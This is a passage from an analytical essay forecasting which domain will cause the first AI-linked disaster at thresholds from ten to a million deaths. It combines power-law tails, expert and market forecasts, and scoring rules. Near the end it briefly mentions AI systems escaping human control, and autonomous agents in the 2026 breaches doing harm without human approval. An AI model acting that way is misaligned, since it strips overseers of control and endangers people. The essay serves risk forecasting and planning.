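| Alpha for biological attacks, low case | 0.5 | sourced, but includes chemical attacks |
| Extra biological attacks because of AI, low case | 10% | assumed |
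| AI-enabled epidemics with 100,000 deaths, high case | 0.012 a year | sourced (1.5% minus the 0.3% baseline) |
| Alpha for epidemics, high case | 0.34 | sourced above 33,000 deaths, assumed below |
| Infrastructure accidents that cost at least $1 billion | 0.1 to 0.3 a year | assumed |
| Infrastructure accidents with at least 1,000 deaths | 0.02 a year | one event (Bhopal) in an assumed 50 years |
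| Share of those accidents that AI will cause | 0.1% to 10% | assumed |
| Cyberattacks that cost at least $10 billion | 0.05 a year | one event (NotPetya) in an assumed 20 years |
| Alpha for cyberattacks | 0.7 to 1 | sourced, partly from records lost |
| Extra cyberattacks because of AI | 5% to 100% | assumed |

The resulting exceedance rates, per year, are for harms that AI adds.

| Domain | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 1 million deaths | Basis |
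|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.002 to 0.13 | 0.0002 to 0.06 | 0.000006 to 0.005 | low end: past attacks and an assumed AI effect; high end: expert forecasts |
| Infrastructure accidents | 0.0001 to 0.03 | 0.00002 to 0.002 | close to 0 | assumed, apart from one event |
| Cyberattacks | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.0001 to 0.006 | close to 0 | one event and a sourced tail, otherwise assumed |

The middle rate for accidents is based on deaths. Extending the blackout tail from $1 billion to $200 billion would give a rate of at most about 0.0004 a year, even with an alpha of 0.8. The zeros in the last column are also assumptions, but fairly safe ones, because a blackout would have to kill about 4,000 times as many people as the Texas storm to reach a million deaths.

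For biological weapons, the high estimate at a million deaths is about 900 times the low one. Nearly all of that gap comes from the choice between extrapolating from past attacks and trusting expert forecasts. A new laboratory trial would do little to close it, because even a finding of a fivefold benefit to novices only slightly more than doubled the risk that Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected.

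## A worked forecast at three thresholds

The forecast below combines the ranges estimated for each domain. Most of its inputs are assumptions, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not reliable enough to quote as a prediction.

The forecast has five domains: consumer products, software, infrastructure, biological weapons and "other". The first two are unchanged. Infrastructure combines accidents with cyberattacks, and "other" covers transport, military systems and anything nobody has thought of.

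All the harms of one attack or outbreak count as one event, as the harms of one defect did earlier. An event qualifies if it probably wouldn't have happened without an AI system. Its domain is set by whatever directly caused the harm, so a pathogen released during a war counts under biological weapons. A strike doesn't count if commanders ordered it on the target it hit, because otherwise another strike like the one on Jabalia could settle the forecast for the ten-death threshold almost at once.

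### Inputs and results

The earlier estimates used thresholds that mixed deaths with dollars. Separating the two takes some new inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot defects with at least 10 deaths | ten times the rate at 100 deaths, up to 1.6 a year | assumed; the ceiling comes from four years without an established case |
| Share of $1 billion software failures and cyberattacks that kill at least 10 people | 1% to 30% | assumed |
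| Alpha for deaths in those events | 1 to 1.5 | assumed |
| Alpha for deaths in infrastructure accidents | 1 | assumed |
| Other events with at least 10 deaths | 0.01 to 1 a year, with alpha = 1 | assumed |
| Other events with at least 1 million deaths | 0.00001 to 0.008 a year | low end assumed, high end from a forecast |

The last figure is based on a forecast by Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters. They gave a 10% chance that within the next ten years AI would kill more than a million people in a single year, and a 2.2% chance for biological weapons. Converting both to yearly rates and subtracting leaves about 0.008 a year for other kinds of AI disaster. This is a reasonable high value but a poor central one, because at least one forecaster counted wars fought with AI, and individual answers ranged from 1% to 40%.

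The central value for each domain is the geometric mean of its low and high values, √(low × high). If a domain has two parts, such as accidents and attacks, its central value is the sum of the parts' central values. Each cell below gives the low, central and high rates in events per thousand years.

| Domain | 10 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 3 / 69 / 1,600 | 0.003 / 0.3 / 30 | close to 0 |
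| Software | 0.03 / 1.5 / 75 | 0.00003 / 0.005 / 0.75 | close to 0 |
| Infrastructure | 2.1 / 24 / 350 | 0.02 / 0.21 / 3.5 | close to 0 |
| Biological weapons | 1.9 / 23 / 270 | 0.19 / 3.3 / 57 | 0.006 / 0.18 / 5.5 |
| Other | 10 / 100 / 1,000 | 0.11 / 1.3 / 18 | 0.01 / 0.29 / 8.3 |

Consumer products get a zero at a million deaths because a chatbot defect would have to raise the suicide rate among 500 million users more than twentyfold for a year to cause that many deaths. The chance that a domain comes first is its central rate divided by the total for that column, as in the first-domain formula.

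| Domain | First at 10 deaths | First at 1,000 deaths | First at 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 32% | 6% | close to 0 |
| Software | 1% | less than 1% | close to 0 |
| Infrastructure | 11% | 4% | close to 0 |
| Biological weapons | 10% | 65% | 39% |
| Other | 46% | 25% | 61% |
| Expected wait | 4.6 years | about 200 years | about 2,100 years |

Consumer products are about three times as likely as biological weapons to cause the first disaster with at least ten deaths, but biological weapons are eleven times as likely to cause the first with at least a thousand. This is the crossover described earlier, using rates that at least resemble those in the real domains.

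The central values are also a poor basis for the final probabilities, for the same reason that a middle value of alpha was. Suppose each domain independently has a 25% chance of taking its low value, a 50% chance of taking its central value and a 25% chance of taking its high value. Averaging over all the combinations lowers the probability that the first disaster with a thousand deaths involves biological weapons from 65% to about 43%, with "other" at 26% and consumer products at 20%. At ten deaths, "other" and consumer products are nearly level, at 34% and 31%. At a million deaths, "other" is at 55% and biological weapons are at 45%.

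Averaging affects the date even more. At the central rates, the chance of an event with at least a thousand deaths in the five years to the end of 2031 is 2.5%. After averaging, it is 13%, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that one of the high values is right.

### The same forecast in dollars

At $1 billion, the rates for software, infrastructure and biological weapons come from the earlier estimates. The ranges for consumer products and "other" are assumptions. The dollar figures include only economic damage, not loss of life.

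| Domain | Rate at $1 billion, per thousand years | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4% |
| Software | 3 / 28 / 250 | 12% |
| Infrastructure | 13 / 81 / 530 | 34% |
| Biological weapons | 2 / 16 / 130 | 7% |
| Other | 10 / 100 / 1,000 | 43% |

Nearly all of the infrastructure rate comes from cyberattacks. In newer work on these, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) count two worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) that have cost at least $1 billion since 2009, or about 13% a year. They also surveyed a small group of security experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They asked respondents to imagine a freely available model, without safeguards, that let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the powerful exploits such worms need. Under that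 assumption, the median expert's estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 rose 3.5-fold, to 41%, and the median superforecaster's rose threefold, to 15%.

If the rate of $1 billion worms also tripled, AI would add about 250 per thousand years, and infrastructure would lead with 62%. But each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and the condition is demanding. The most capable hacking models have so far been released with restrictions. Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos would meet the condition if someone released it openly and without safeguards.

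### Which changes reverse the ranking

The next table shows how the forecast changes when one domain at a time moves from its central to its high value and the others stay the same. Each cell gives the domain that is then most likely to come first and its chance of doing so.

| Domain raised | 10 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | other, 46% | biological, 65% | other, 61% | other, 43% |
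| Consumer products | consumer, 91% | consumer, 86% | no change | consumer and other, 31% each |
| Software | other, 34% | biological, 56% | no change | software, 55% |
| Infrastructure | infrastructure, 64% | infrastructure, 42% | no change | infrastructure, 77% |
| Biological weapons | biological, 58% | biological, 97% | biological, 95% | biological, 36% |
| Other | other, 89% | other, 83% | other, 98% | other, 88% |

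Every domain except software can become the most likely source of the first disaster measured in deaths if its own high estimate is right. Software can't, because so few software failures kill anyone directly. At the thousand-death threshold, infrastructure overtakes biological weapons by only 42% to 39%, so a slightly different assumption about either would be enough to reverse their order.

A forecaster with limited time should work on the inputs that change which disaster is forecast to come first in the most columns. The inputs for biological weapons change the result in three of the four columns, and those for consumer products change it in two and produce a tie in a third. More precise figures for software would hardly affect the forecasts measured in deaths.

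### How the boundaries between domains pick the winner

Forecasters who agree on every estimate can also disagree about which domain comes first if they group the disasters differently. At $1 billion, "other" leads infrastructure by 43% to 34%. If a forecaster merges software with infrastructure, because a faulty update and a cyberattack both bring down computers, the merged domain leads with 46%. If the forecaster splits infrastructure into attacks and accidents, attacks get 34%, accidents get less than 1%, and "other" leads again. Moving the attacks into software would put software first with 46% and leave infrastructure with less than 1%.

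The choice of categories helps "other" most. It leads the earlier tables mostly because the forecaster put several unrelated kinds of disaster into it. If transport, military systems and unforeseen causes each account for a third of "other", none has more than 15% at ten deaths, and consumer products lead with 32%. With the same split, infrastructure leads at $1 billion. At a million deaths transport drops out, and if "other" is divided equally between military and unforeseen causes, biological weapons lead with 39%, against 31% for each of those two.

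Some ways of dividing disasters into domains are more useful than others, though none is the correct one. A domain should probably match something a person could act on, such as a regulator's remit or an insurance policy's coverage. The forecaster should choose the domains before calculating, then publish the rate for each one as well as which is forecast to come first, so that readers can regroup the rates.

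### Common errors

Ranking domains by number of incidents is an easy mistake because the counts are public. It favours scams and faked videos, which fill the databases but rarely do much damage individually. Yearly totals mislead in the same way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, but every theft in that total could have been far below $1 billion. The counts also depend on what is being counted. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* puts the AI Incident Database at more than 5,000 entries, but the database's newest incident was number 1828, presumably because several reports can describe one incident.

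The opposite mistake is to rank domains by their worst case, which puts biological weapons first at every threshold, even though they have only a 10% chance of coming first when the threshold is ten deaths. Both mistakes produce a ranking that stays the same whatever threshold the forecaster uses.

Mixed thresholds are harder to spot. The sign is that the domains being compared have different units or different minimums. The 41% forecast for a $10 billion worm is 27 times the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional 1.5% for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, but the epidemic threshold is about a hundred times higher. One version of GovAI's bioterrorism report equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, and another equates 10,000 deaths with $120 billion, which works out to $8 million to $12 million per death. At those rates, $10 billion corresponds to roughly 1,000 deaths. Lowering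 the epidemic threshold to 1,000 deaths, with an alpha of 0.34, raises the epidemic forecast to about 7%, so the worm is only six times as likely.

You can usually tell that a forecaster has left out "other" by adding up the probabilities of the named domains, which will come to exactly 100%. Leaving it out would raise consumer products from 32% to 59% at the ten-death threshold, and biological weapons from 39% to nearly 100% at the million-death threshold. Samotsvety tried to list everything that could kill a million people in a year, from wars to asteroids, and still gave a 21% chance over ten years to something not on the list. Only war and natural pandemics got higher probabilities.

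The last error is to predict that one kind of disaster will come first when the ranges overlap. At a thousand deaths, the high value for consumer products is about nine times the central value for biological weapons. Biological weapons have a 43% chance of coming first, so it would be misleading to say that they will.

### Stating the forecast so that someone can score it

Besides a threshold and an event rule, a forecast that someone can score needs a closing date and a probability for each outcome, including the chance that nothing happens in time. Using the averaged rates and the rules above, the forecast for the first event with at least 1,000 deaths between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2031 would be:

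| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons first | 6.8% |
| Consumer products first | 3.4% |
| Other first | 2.4% |
| Infrastructure first | 0.5% |
| Software first | 0.1% |
| None by the end of 2031 | 86.8% |

(The decimals are shown only so that the column adds up to 100%.) Biological weapons account for about half of the early disasters here, compared with 43% when there is no deadline. The share is higher because, if a disaster comes early, one of the high values was most likely right.

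Two common ways to score a probability forecast are the *Brier score*, which squares the gap between each probability and what happened, and the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better on both, and both are *proper* scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The logarithmic score suits rare disasters better. If a disaster happens, forecasters who gave it 0.1% and 0.001% have nearly identical Brier scores, but logarithmic scores of 6.9 and 11.5.

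Either way, one outcome shows very little about how good a forecast was. Suppose a rival forecaster swaps the probabilities for biological weapons and consumer products. If nothing happens by 2031, the two forecasters get the same score. If a chatbot defect kills a thousand people, the rival will have given that outcome twice the probability, so a reader who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now favor the rival's, but only by two to one. On a Metaculus question about AI safety by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), the community gave a 1% chance to something that then didn't happen. In the yes-or-no version of the Brier score, the penalty for that forecast is 0.0001, and the penalty for a 5% forecast would have been only 0.0025.

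Judging forecasters only after a disaster, by who predicted it, favors those who exaggerate. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a simulation. An "extremist" who always predicted far too high had a mean squared error of 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the best possible forecaster. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters therefore have an incentive to exaggerate, since they face no penalty if no disaster happens and gain a lot if one does.

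Forecasters can also be punished for failing to warn of a disaster. An Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, though the scientists were later acquitted. The remedy is to register forecasts in advance and score all of them, including those for years without a disaster. Forecasts at the ten-death threshold and over shorter periods could be scored sooner, although a good record on them would be weak evidence of accuracy at the million-death threshold.

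### What a forecast of the first disaster is for

Some critics think that even a well-scored forecast of this kind answers the wrong question. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that a yes-or-no forecast leaves out how bad the event will be, and that under a heavy tail this is most of what matters. For a power law with alpha above 1, the expected loss from events beyond a high threshold K is roughly

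expected loss = alpha/(alpha − 1) × K × chance of reaching K

Multiplying the threshold K by the probability of exceeding it underestimates the expected harm by a factor of 2 when alpha is 2, and by nearly 8 when alpha is 1.15, because it treats every disaster as if it were exactly at the threshold. Taleb compares a forecast of "disaster" to health insurance that pays a fixed sum if the customer is "very ill", whatever the illness.

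In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) call averages unforecastable when alpha is 1 or less, and unforecastable in practice up to about 2.5. Cirillo repeats this rule in a chapter of the review *Forecasting* (2020). The three authors also use the word "masquerade" to dismiss tournaments in which superforecasters estimate the chance of crossing a threshold. They accept that this chance can be forecastable even when the average isn't, but they consider it useless for managing risk, because a small error in the probability of an extreme event can mean an enormous error in the expected loss. The first-domain formula uses only such chances, so the infinite averages don't invalidate it.

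Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the two approaches need each other. The superforecasting research used questions with quick answers and probabilities between roughly 10% and 90%, and was never meant to estimate tail risks. They concede that its gains in accuracy may disappear for very rare events, and say that nobody has tested how rare events must be before this happens. Their main counterargument is that preparing for every conceivable catastrophe would be ruinously expensive, so someone has to decide which warnings to ignore, and that decision rests on probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. They add that if warnings were not weighed by probability, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a technology.

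Taleb and colleagues reserve their precautionary rule for processes that multiply and threaten whole systems. That includes contagious pathogens and arguably computer worms, but not chatbot defects. The rule provides no way to divide money between pathogens and worms.

A planner might have enough money to halve either the risk from consumer products or the risk from biological weapons. Consumer products are three times as likely to cause the first event with at least ten deaths. But at the central rates, such events would kill an average of about 4.5 people a year through consumer products. They would kill about 310 a year through biological weapons if no event could exceed a million deaths, and about 57,000 a year if the limit were everyone alive. As Taleb would expect, the average for biological weapons depends almost entirely on a limit that nobody knows. Even at the lower limit, though,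 it is about 70 times the average for consumer products. The planner should therefore spend the money on reducing the risk from biological weapons, unless halving it costs more than 70 times as much as halving the risk from consumer products.

The planner still couldn't have made this choice from the worst case alone. A disaster that would kill all eight billion people, but has a one in a trillion chance of happening each year, causes 0.008 expected deaths a year, far fewer than the chatbots do. Tetlock and colleagues are right that the planner needs at least a rough probability to tell such a scenario apart from a pandemic.

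The forecast of the first disaster is more useful for cheap preparations. The planner could decide now who would investigate a chatbot defect, and require companies to keep the conversation logs needed to determine whether the defect had killed anyone. Publishing the reasons for the larger spending on guarding against biological weapons would also be wise, if done before the first disaster. If a consumer product does cause that disaster, the planner will face strong pressure to move the money, even though the disaster was roughly what they expected.

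## Checking the result against published forecasts

The worked forecast can be compared with published ones, but comparing the percentages directly would be misleading because the thresholds differ so much. The forecasts can still be checked for consistency. If every event that meets one definition also meets a second, looser one, the first can't be more probable than the second over the same period. Some lightly traded markets on Manifold once broke this rule, giving a 55% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance that one would kill at least 10,000.

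### The published numbers on one scale

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel in May and June 2026. Alongside the median expert's 62% for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70% and the general public 35%. Experts and superforecasters also said when they would expect the event if it did happen. Both groups gave even odds that it would come by 2035 and one chance in four that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. (This is only approximate, because a product of two medians need not match anyone's actual view.)

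On Metaculus, 141 forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and 41 forecasters gave a 40% chance that one would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. Both figures date from around October 2025 and come from the list of related questions beside dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023).

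The table adds two of the risks rated by Saeri and colleagues and two estimates by Samotsvety. The last column shows each chance as a constant rate, calculated with the formula used earlier, −ln(1 − p)/t.

| Forecast | Minimum harm | Chance | Events per thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, lower question | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 80% before 2032 | 260 |
| Metaculus, higher question | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 40% before 2032 | 82 |
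| LEAP experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 16% by the end of 2031 | 31 |
| Saeri and colleagues, weapons and cyberattacks | 1 million deaths or $100 billion | 21.0% in five years | 47 |
| Saeri and colleagues, false information | 1 million deaths or $100 billion | 12.8% in five years | 27 |
| Samotsvety, AI | 1 million deaths in a year | 10% in ten years | 11 |
| Samotsvety, biological weapons | 1 million deaths in a year | 2.2% in ten years | 2 |

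Two rows fail the test against LEAP. Their rates are higher than LEAP's, although their stricter thresholds should make them lower. Anything that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion also meets LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion. Yet the Metaculus question with the higher threshold has more than twice LEAP's rate, and it counts only malfunctions. The row for weapons and cyberattacks has the same damage threshold as LEAP but a far higher death threshold, and it covers only one of the kinds of AI disaster that LEAP includes.

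### Timing at fifty deaths

The LEAP experts' dates imply about 31 events per thousand years until the end of 2031, 51 from then until 2035, and 40 from 2035 to 2050. The rate is nearly constant, which is odd for a technology whose use has been growing several-fold a year. Perhaps the experts expect safeguards to improve about as fast as use grows. They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, so they evidently don't expect governments to wait for a disaster. Or they may have picked round years without thinking much about the rate in between.

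The worked forecast has no column for 50 deaths, so the 50-death rates below come from a straight line on logarithmic axes between each domain's central rates at 10 and 1,000 deaths.

| Domain | Central rate at 50 deaths, per thousand years | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 10 | 21% |
| Software | 0.2 | less than 1% |
| Infrastructure | 5 | 9% |
| Biological weapons | 12 | 24% |
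| Other | 22 | 45% |

The total is about 49 events per thousand years, or a 70% chance by the end of 2050, which happens to be the superforecasters' number. (The $100 billion alternative would add very little.)

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because averaging over the low, central and high values, as the worked forecast did for its final probabilities, gives about a 59% chance by the end of 2031, compared with LEAP's 16%. Most of the excess comes from the high values for consumer products and "other", which are about 400 and 250 events per thousand years at this threshold. Cutting the weight on every high value from 25% to 5%, and moving the other 20 percentage points to the central value, lowers the chance to 28%.

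Someone who trusts LEAP should lower the rates for smaller disasters. But at a threshold of 1,000 deaths, the averaged forecast gave 13% by the end of 2031, well below the 40% on Metaculus, so someone who trusts Metaculus should probably raise the rates for larger disasters instead.

Goedecke suggests a date by analogy. The first mass-casualty railway disaster came 17 years after the first public passenger train, and the first mass-casualty airline disaster came 11 years after the first passenger flight. The same gaps, counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, would put the first AI disaster between 2033 and 2039. LEAP's conditional median of 2035 falls inside that range, but two hand-picked cases provide little evidence of a general pattern.

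### Why infrastructure leads LEAP's list

LEAP's forecasters ranked infrastructure errors and cyberattacks first, then military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. The threshold of 50 deaths in one event helps explain parts of this order. A failure at a chemical plant, a dam or a railway signalling system could kill that many people. Chatbot deaths would meet the threshold only if many separate deaths were counted together, and chatbots are missing from the list. Deaths beyond 50 make no difference to the threshold, so it doesn't reflect how many more people biological weapons could kill, and the record suggests that attacks seldom kill even 50.

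The threshold doesn't explain why cyberattacks rank above military systems, since the high dollar minimum favours events that kill people. The forecasters may have blamed military deaths on the commanders who used the AI. If they were thinking of cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, the cyberattack category partly overlaps with the infrastructure category.

Here the worked forecast and LEAP do disagree, since the worked forecast gives infrastructure only a 9% chance of coming first at the 50-death threshold. The most likely reason is the time horizon. The worked forecast assumes that AI will cause between 0.1% and 10% of infrastructure accidents in the next few years. LEAP's forecast covers the period to 2050, and the panel's dates put half of the probability after 2035, when AI may be running much more of the equipment. The worked forecast's inputs imply about 0.4 infrastructure accidents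 a year with at least 50 deaths, from all causes. If AI caused a tenth of them, the rate would be 0.04 a year, about the same as LEAP's average rate for all kinds of AI disaster combined. The panel's order therefore makes sense if AI's share of these accidents rises to the top of the assumed range, but is hard to defend if the share stays near 1%.

Goedecke's candidate, an agent that goes wrong inside a debt-recovery or benefits system, isn't on LEAP's list. An agent is easier to blame than a chatbot. It also takes many steps by itself, so an early mistake can affect all the later steps before anyone checks. In June 2025 he thought that agents had proved useful only in research and coding, but that companies were spending billions of dollars to extend them to other work.

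He expected the agent to be misguided rather than malicious, because a government or large company would choose a model with a good safety record. His worry about malicious AI was that hobbyists might install a heavily modified companion chatbot in a robot. The agent breaches of 2026 support his point that agents can do harm without a person approving each action. They also weaken the case for his confidence in the large laboratories' models, though several of the agents were being tested, not working for customers.

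The two forecasts mostly don't contradict each other. Goedecke sets no minimum, and the harms he describes could affect thousands of people without causing the 50 identifiable deaths that LEAP requires. He also considers only language models. In a footnote, he acknowledges that AI has already played a part in many deaths through self-driving cars, industrial accidents and military targeting, but he sets those aside. That excludes two of the categories on LEAP's list. In both forecasts, the leading non-malicious disaster is an automated system making a mistake that nobody catches in time.

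### A hundred points over five levels

In Saeri and colleagues' survey, the order of risks changes within a single panel. The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and in the later rounds they could read one another's answers and reasons before revising their own. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over five years. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant giving it a 20% chance.

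The team then averaged the experts' points and calculated a mean severity by numbering the levels from 1 to 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points on levels 1 to 5. That risk has a mean severity of 2.55 and a 50% chance of at least "substantial" harm. The mean treats the steps between levels as equal, although a step can multiply the deaths by ten thousand.

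The five risks with the highest means were almost equal, at 3.44 to 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe differed much more. The mean severity of the non-catastrophic outcomes is (mean − 5 × p)/(1 − p), where p is the chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Mean severity without catastrophes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 3.08 |
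| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 3.09 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 3.13 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 3.19 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 3.21 |

The last column is in exactly the reverse order of the one before it. This is partly arithmetic, because when risks have nearly equal means, those with fewer catastrophes must have worse outcomes in the other futures. The gaps in the last column are also small. Still, the panel expected false information to do more harm than weapons and cyberattacks in the futures where neither causes a catastrophe, which is the kind of reversal a crossover threshold would produce.

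The figures in the table don't determine the order of the risks at the middle levels of harm. The estimated chance of at least "severe" harm is between 28% and 76% for weapons and cyberattacks, and between 31% and 77% for false information. At the lower level of "substantial" harm, which starts at one death or $1 million, the chance is above 60% for all five risks. The experts were fairly sure that each risk would do some damage, but much less sure how much.

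A larger reversal involves "overreliance and unsafe use", the category closest to consumer chatbots, which covers emotional dependence on AI and trusting it in a medical emergency. It ranked eighth of 24 when experts picked the three risks they were most concerned would cause harm, but 20th by severity. Frequency could explain the gap, because the question about concern set no minimum size for the harm, and chatbot harms are common and mostly small. The gap could also reflect who answered each question, since all the experts could choose any risk as a concern, but only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale misses some of what worries them.

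### Yearly totals and single events

According to MIT FutureTech, the survey asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over five years, not how likely a single event was to cause it. Many experts seem to have added up harms across the world and over several years. One wrote that losses from discriminatory AI would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year. Another, quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, objected that 200 graphic designers out of work for a year, on salaries of $50,000, would already take the total past $1 million. Their lost salaries would come to $10 million, which is enough for the "substantial" level, though most people would not call it an AI disaster.

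The scale itself encouraged such totals. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial minimum for "catastrophic" at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot with six experts, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Losses may soon reach even the higher figure. Assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would be at least $93 billion by 2031. A few years of such losses would total well over $100 billion, even if no single theft were large enough to make the news.

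This difference in counting probably explains much of why one risk in Saeri and colleagues' survey has a higher rate than all of LEAP's disasters combined. The survey also covered harms to privacy, democracy and civil rights, which can count without any deaths or financial losses.

Another part of the gap may come from how each group combined its answers. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. Samotsvety's six forecasters, for example, gave answers for AI of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, which have a mean of 17% and a median of 13%. Samotsvety used the geometric mean of the odds and got 10%, so the choice of method alone can change the result by a factor of 1.7.

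The best-known result from Saeri and colleagues is that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They call 10% a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. False information, at 12.8%, has an uncertainty range from 8.9% to 18.1%, so its true value could fall on either side of 10%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, nonetheless lists the count of 18 as its first finding.

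The 18 chances also can't be combined into one. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same few catastrophes accounted for all 18 risks, the combined chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined chance, and they think the catastrophes are probably correlated.

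### The tail implied by two Metaculus questions

The Metaculus pair covers the same period with the same wording, so it comes closer than the other forecasts to showing how fast forecasters think large disasters thin out. An 80% chance of at least one event implies −ln(0.2) = 1.61 expected events before 2032, and a 40% chance implies −ln(0.6) = 0.51. The first is about 3.15 times the second. If events qualify by their deaths, the higher question requires ten times as many, so

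alpha = ln(3.15)/ln(10) = 0.50

That is a very heavy tail: almost a third of the disasters that kill at least 100 people kill at least 1,000. The invented domain B has the same alpha. But if events qualify by their cost, the damage threshold in the higher question is 200 times as large, and alpha is ln(3.15)/ln(200), or only 0.22. Because an event can qualify either way, the two questions don't determine a single alpha for deaths or for dollars.

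The result also changes with the forecasts. In earlier copies of the two Metaculus questions, from around the turn of 2025, the median forecast was 75% for the lower threshold and 25% for the higher, which gives an alpha of 0.68 in deaths. The mean forecasts on the same pages, 64.1% and 30.5%, give an alpha of 0.45.

The two questions were also answered by different groups of forecasters. At most 41 of the 141 people who answered the lower-threshold question can have answered the higher one, and those who answered the higher one may be unusually worried about AI. If they would have given 95% on the lower-threshold question, alpha would be 0.77. An estimate between 0.4 and 0.8 seems fair if events qualify by their deaths. That range is consistent with the heavy tails found for epidemics and data breaches but doesn't confirm them.

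A LessWrong post subtracted an older 25% forecast for the question with the higher minimum from the 80% forecast for the one with the lower minimum, and called the remaining 55% the probability of a disaster between the two sizes. The subtraction is valid, but it gives the probability that at least one event reaches the lower minimum and none reaches the higher. It therefore excludes every future that has both a medium-sized disaster and a very large one.

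Under the Poisson model, the chance of at least one disaster between the two minimum sizes is 73%. For a forecast of the first disaster, the useful figure is the 66% chance that the first event to reach the lower minimum happens before 2032 and falls short of the higher minimum.

Neither question separates disasters by domain. Metaculus also forecast an 11% chance that a cyberattack on AI systems would cause a significant blackout in the United States before 2028. But a "significant" blackout could easily cause fewer than 100 deaths and less than $1 billion in damage, so the 11% can't be used as infrastructure's share of the 80%.

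The word "malfunction" in the published question matters as much as the two minimums. A draft of a very similar question in the LessWrong discussion *What could small scale disasters from AI look like* has the same minimums but uses the phrase "precipitated by AI". Its writer wanted to catch early disasters that would alert people to the difficulty of controlling AI. The first reply proposed the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software as an example. The draft wording could also have covered a biological attack planned with AI, which the published question excludes.

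### A million deaths and beyond

Samotsvety's estimates are from 2024, before most of the evidence about AI agents. They are also a poor independent check, because the worked forecast already used them for its high value for "other" disasters, and one Samotsvety forecaster cited the higher Metaculus question, then at 25%, to explain an answer. After averaging, the worked forecast gives about a 3.5% chance of an AI disaster with a million deaths in ten years, roughly a third of Samotsvety's 10%.

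Extending the tail of the Metaculus forecast from 1,000 deaths to a million, with alpha = 0.5, gives about 2.6 events per thousand years, a quarter of Samotsvety's rate for AI. Samotsvety allowed for more causes. It would count an AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war under AI, biological weapons and war, while the Metaculus questions would exclude it because nothing had malfunctioned.

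One forecaster's reasoning shows what drives the highest estimates. The forecaster gave superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths in a year at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't. The total is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. More than two thirds of that comes from a technology that doesn't exist yet, so a record of smaller incidents could barely change the estimate.

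By contrast, all three answers for biological weapons were between 2% and 2.5%. Even if every biological attack in that estimate used AI, most of the 10% for AI would have to come from other causes, such as war or AI systems escaping human control. Samotsvety's forecasters therefore seem to expect most of the risk from AI disasters on the scale of a million deaths to come from outside biology.

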